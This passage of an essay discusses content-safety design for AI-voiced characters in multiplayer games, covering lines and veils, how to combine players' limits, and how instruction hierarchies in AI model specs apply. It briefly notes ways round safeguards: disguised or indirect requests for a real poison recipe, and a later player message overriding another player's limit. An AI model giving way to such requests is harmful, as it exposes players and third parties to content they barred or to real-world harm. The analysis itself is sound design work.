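The closest existing example is Alchemy, a platform for playing tabletop games online. Each player saves lines and veils to a profile, either from a prepared list or in their own words. According to Alchemy's guide to its safety tools, these limits then apply automatically to every game the player joins. The GM and all the players can open a combined list of everyone's limits, which doesn't show who set each one. The GM can also add content warnings, which people see before they join or watch a game.

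Alchemy has an X-Card too. A player selects it from the options menu, and everyone else gets a notification that somebody is uncomfortable with the subject. This is more private than touching a card on a table, but slower, since the player has to find the menu first.

The combined list gives players less privacy in a small group. If only two people have filled it in, each can work out the other's fears by crossing out their own. The same limits may also not suit every group a player joins. Ines might accept a frightening scene with Maya and Tom that she would never want with strangers, so a game should let her adjust her profile for each group.

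Alchemy only passes the information on, and a human GM decides what to do with it, but software that runs an AI character needs a rule for combining the lists. The obvious rule is to apply the strictest setting, so a line overrides a veil and a veil overrides permission. Tabletop groups do roughly this when they leave out a topic because one member can't bear it.

This rule works much better for four friends than for fifty strangers. Suppose a game has 40 topics and each player bars five of them at random. The chance that one player leaves a given topic allowed is 35 in 40, or 0.875. The chance that *n* players all leave it allowed is 0.875ⁿ, so on average the group bars 40 × (1 − 0.875ⁿ) topics. Four players bar about 17 topics on average. Fifty players bar nearly all 40, with only about a 5% chance that even one topic is still allowed.

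Real preferences overlap, which helps. For example, far more people will bar sexual violence than snowstorms. The last column of the table assumes that each player chooses four of their five limits from the same ten common topics and one from the other 30.

| Players | Topics barred if limits are random | Topics barred if most limits are common ones |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 17 | 13 |
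| **10** | 29 | 19 |
| **50** | 40 | 34 |

With fifty players, all ten common topics disappear, as they probably would under any cautious policy. Of the other 30 topics, 24 also disappear because each player has brought one unusual limit. If everyone's limits came from the ten common topics, those 30 would remain available however many people joined. In a large group, respecting rare limits therefore removes more topics than respecting common ones, and rare limits are the ones an age rating is least likely to cover.

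A game could combine the limits of just the players who can hear a character, who may be far fewer than the players in the match. Vader, for example, responded to players near him. But if the innkeeper drops his story about spiders whenever Ines walks in, the others will soon know what she is afraid of. Keeping the same limits for the whole session, whether or not she is present, would protect her better.

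A studio could also sort players by preference before they meet. Three yes-or-no questions about gore, romance and horror produce eight kinds of group, which a popular game could fill. Ten questions produce 1,024, so if 5,000 people were waiting and their answers were spread evenly, each group would have about five people. Sorting therefore works for a few broad preferences but not for phobias, which would require too many questions. It also separates friends who want different things, even if they bought the game to play together.

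Filtering the text separately for each player would let the friends play in the same game. Tom could read a full description of a wound while Ines reads only that the guard is hurt. This works for veils, because the event is the same for both players and only the description differs. It doesn't work for lines, because the players can't share a story if the guard tortured someone in Tom's version but not in Ines's. The filter also can't stop Tom from describing the details to Ines over voice chat.

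Voting would be a bad way to set content limits. If four players had random limits, a rule that barred a topic only when at least three of them objected would overrule about 96% of each player's limits. A line is meant to protect a player even when nobody else shares her fear. Players could still vote on matters that no one finds unbearable, such as whether the innkeeper should be funny or gloomy.

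A studio could reasonably apply the strictest setting chosen by any player in a private group, sort strangers by their answers to a few broad questions, and use a mild common standard for crowds. Each player could filter descriptions further. Someone with a rare phobia would still be safest in a small group, as in tabletop games.

### When a player objects to the AI

None of these lists has an entry for the AI itself, although some players would rule it out. Hirt and Lee argue in *Adventurers and Algorithms* that common tabletop safety frameworks don't consider AI tools at all. They analyzed 326 comments on five Reddit posts about using AI in tabletop games and found that the main safety concern was whether the GM had told the players about the AI. One commenter was disappointed to learn that AI had generated most of a GM's first homemade adventure. Another thought the key question was "are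 your players okay with you using AI?"

Hirt and Lee suggest adding AI to the consent forms that groups fill in before play. Their sample is small, and much of the discussion was about GMs using AI to prepare material rather than AI characters that talk to players live. Disclosure probably matters at least as much for live characters, since a player may tell an AI innkeeper things she would not want a company's computers to process. The form should include facts about data storage, such as Epic's statement that it doesn't store players' audio from its new characters.

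Commenters also worried about stereotypes. One asked an AI for an Asian vampire and got "Diego 'Rattlesnake' Veracruz" from Hong Kong, who had a zen garden, a magic katana and a sex trade run from a massage parlor. A filter for sex might have removed the sex trade and left the rest. Settings for gore or romance don't address stereotypes, which might bother a player from Hong Kong more than either.

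A form for setting boundaries could at least have separate questions about AI-written dialogue, AI voices and AI pictures, since some people object to a synthetic actor but wouldn't mind software inventing the names of villagers. A single yes-or-no question about AI would be too crude, judging by the range of opinion among GMs. For *Design Considerations for AI-Based Creativity Support Tools in Tabletop Role-Playing Games*, Dodd (2026) surveyed GMs and studied three seasons of a podcast in which people play Dungeons & Dragons with an AI. She sorted the GMs' views into twelve groups and drew up thirteen questions for toolmakers to ask themselves.

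If the strictest setting applies to the whole group here too, one player can remove the AI innkeeper for everyone. A studio can keep the game playable by writing a scripted version of each important character. The scripted innkeeper would be duller, but the group could still find out where the cult is hiding.

### Who should decide what a character may say

People who want adults to control their own fiction point out that nobody in it is real. A reader doesn't need the publisher's permission to turn to the most violent chapter of a novel, and they don't see why he should need a company's permission when software writes the chapter for him. He also knows better than the company which scenes disturb or help him. AI Dungeon's players made similar complaints in 2021. OpenAI's Sam Altman used similar language in October 2025, when he presented the plan for erotica as part of treating adults like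 adults.

This argument is strong for a single-player game, as long as what the software writes would be useless or harmless outside the story. It is weaker at a shared inn, where Tom's choices about his own fiction also determine what Ines hears.

Supporters of uniform rules think players and parents need to know what to expect. Epic's ban on romantic characters applies to every island, so parents don't have to check a separate menu on each one, and Epic can enforce the ban without knowing anyone's age. With a uniform rule, the company doesn't have to collect lists of people's fears, which bullies could use against them. The fifty-player calculation also supports a uniform rule, because combining everyone's limits would forbid nearly everything, so somebody has to choose a standard for the group.

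But a uniform standard has to suit the youngest or most easily upset people it covers, so adults lose scenes that would have harmed nobody. Players can switch to a game with looser rules, and OpenAI (2025) relied partly on this kind of competition in an earlier version of its Model Spec, expecting developers who restrict their users too much to do worse in an open market. That may be true of tools for writing code, but a player whose friends are all in *Fortnite* can't easily switch to another game.

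The two companies whose rules are most relevant here take a third position, letting users and developers choose freely within fixed limits. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec still works this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it sets firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

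The order has five levels. OpenAI's hard rules, which it calls root rules, come first. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary with the product or the user's age. Developers' instructions come third, users' instructions fourth, and guidelines, which the context alone can override, come last. If someone asks for a realistic pirate, for example, the model may swear without separate permission. It might do the same when playing an innkeeper in a rough port, so a studio that wants clean language has to ask for it.

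Anthropic has a comparable arrangement for its Claude models, which serve Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Under Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, operators can loosen or restrict many defaults and decide how much their users may change. Claude should also be more careful about requests to unlock something than about requests to be more cautious. This fits lines and veils well, since players can add a line without permission but may need it to remove a limit. Operators can't stop Claude from pointing someone to emergency help when a life is at risk.

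Supporters of a fixed floor still disagree about what belongs in it. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's revised explanation of what root rules are for puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law. He considers this a mistake, though he notes that most key elements were there before and remain. For roleplay, the emphasis on privacy is welcome because it covers a player who gives a villain his real ex-wife's address. But physical harm should matter at least as much, as when a player uses a story about a poisoned well to learn how to poison a real one.

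The new Spec also says that a model that suspects a person will regret a request may raise the issue and help the person think, but should not treat its guess about a future decision as a decision already made. At the inn, the software could pause to ask Ines whether she really wants to hear how the prisoner died. If she says yes, and nobody else's limit forbids it, the innkeeper should tell her.

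OpenAI's order could undo a group's agreement, because when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. That is sensible when one person changes her mind, but a game might send all four players' chat to the model as user messages. Suppose Ines types at eight o'clock that she wants no torture, and at nine Tom asks the innkeeper what the cult did to his brother, "with all the details". The order doesn't rank players separately, so Tom's later request could override Ines's limit.

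The studio can prevent this by putting the group's limits in its own instructions to the AI, which take priority over anything players type. Players should be able to change limits only through the settings menu, and each player should be able to loosen only their own. Otherwise Tom could loosen Ines's limits by telling the innkeeper that she has changed her mind.

### Five layers for one innkeeper

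Suppose Maya, Tom, Ines and Sam are playing an online fantasy game rated PEGI 16. They stop at an inn near a cult's hideout. The innkeeper is an AI character who knows the way into the hideout, and the cult murdered his brother. Five layers of rules could apply to him.

| Layer | Who sets it? | At the inn | How could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed floor** | The law and the model's developer | He gives no poison recipe that would work in reality | A player disguises the request |
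| **Studio range** | The studio, within the age rating | He can describe a murder, but not in gory detail | The model changes after the game gets its rating |
| **Table agreement** | The group, with the strictest limit winning | He tells no stories about torture | Too many limits leave him with nothing to talk about |
| **Personal boundary** | Each player, for her own character and screen | He doesn't flirt with Ines's character | Another player passes on what she chose not to see |
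| **Stop signal** | Any player, at any moment | He falls silent | The button is hard to reach, or somebody abuses it |

If any layer forbids something, no other layer can permit it. This rule resolves most conflicts between the layers. Even if all four players agree to ask for a real recipe for poisoning a well, the floor still forbids it, because the recipe could harm people who didn't agree. The innkeeper can instead sell them an invented root that grows only in the cult's forest, which works just as well for the story.

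If the four are adults and want more gore than the rating allows, the studio's range still applies. The studio used the rating to tell every buyer, including the parents of 16-year-olds, what the game contains. It could sell a separate adult edition with a wider range, but it shouldn't let a group vote to exceed the rating.

The limits a group agrees on override any one player's wish for content beyond them. Suppose Tom wants to hear about a torture scene, but Ines has barred torture. The innkeeper, an AI character, then says only that the cult killed his brother. If Tom later plays alone, the game could relax Ines's veils (content that can happen but isn't described), because she won't read those descriptions. Her lines (content kept out of the story entirely) should stay, because whatever the innkeeper reveals becomes part of the story she rejoins.

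A personal boundary covers things that one player can avoid without changing the game for the others. For example, the innkeeper can flirt with Tom's character and be merely polite to Ines's. If Ines doesn't want to hear any flirting, a private filter may not be enough in a game with voices, so she should be able to extend her boundary to the whole table.

Occasionally the studio has to refuse a player's limit. Sam's cousin wants to join but has ruled out alcohol, and much of the adventure takes place in a bar. The studio could have the innkeeper serve non-alcoholic cider. If it hasn't built that option, the game should warn her about the alcohol before she joins, as Alchemy does with its content warnings. Accepting her limit and then ignoring it would be worse than never offering the choice.

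The stop signal overrides the story, the table agreement and the player's earlier choices. Sam can press the button halfway through the innkeeper's account of his brother's death, even after marking murder green. The innkeeper stops talking immediately, and the game offers a rewind or a fast-forward without announcing who pressed the button. The signal shouldn't remove messages that the floor requires, so if the software has just given a player a crisis line number, the number stays on the screen.

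Each layer could also fail in other ways. An indirect question like the one that worked on Vader could get around the floor, so the studio has to check what the innkeeper's answer would let someone do, as well as how the player asked. The range depends on tests that may be out of date. Language models still sometimes cross written limits, and a table with 17 barred topics has more limits to cross than a player with five. A separate filter should therefore check each reply against the combined list before anyone hears it.

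The stop button needs different rules among strangers. In Maya's group, it should halt the scene for everyone, because the four of them will want to sort it out together. On a public server, a bored player could use it to silence the innkeeper every ten seconds, or to escape a fight he was losing. The button there should mute the character only for the player who pressed it and move that player somewhere quiet, while the others carry on. The player shouldn't lose progress or gain any advantage. If many different players press it during the same speech, the studio should remove the speech and review it.
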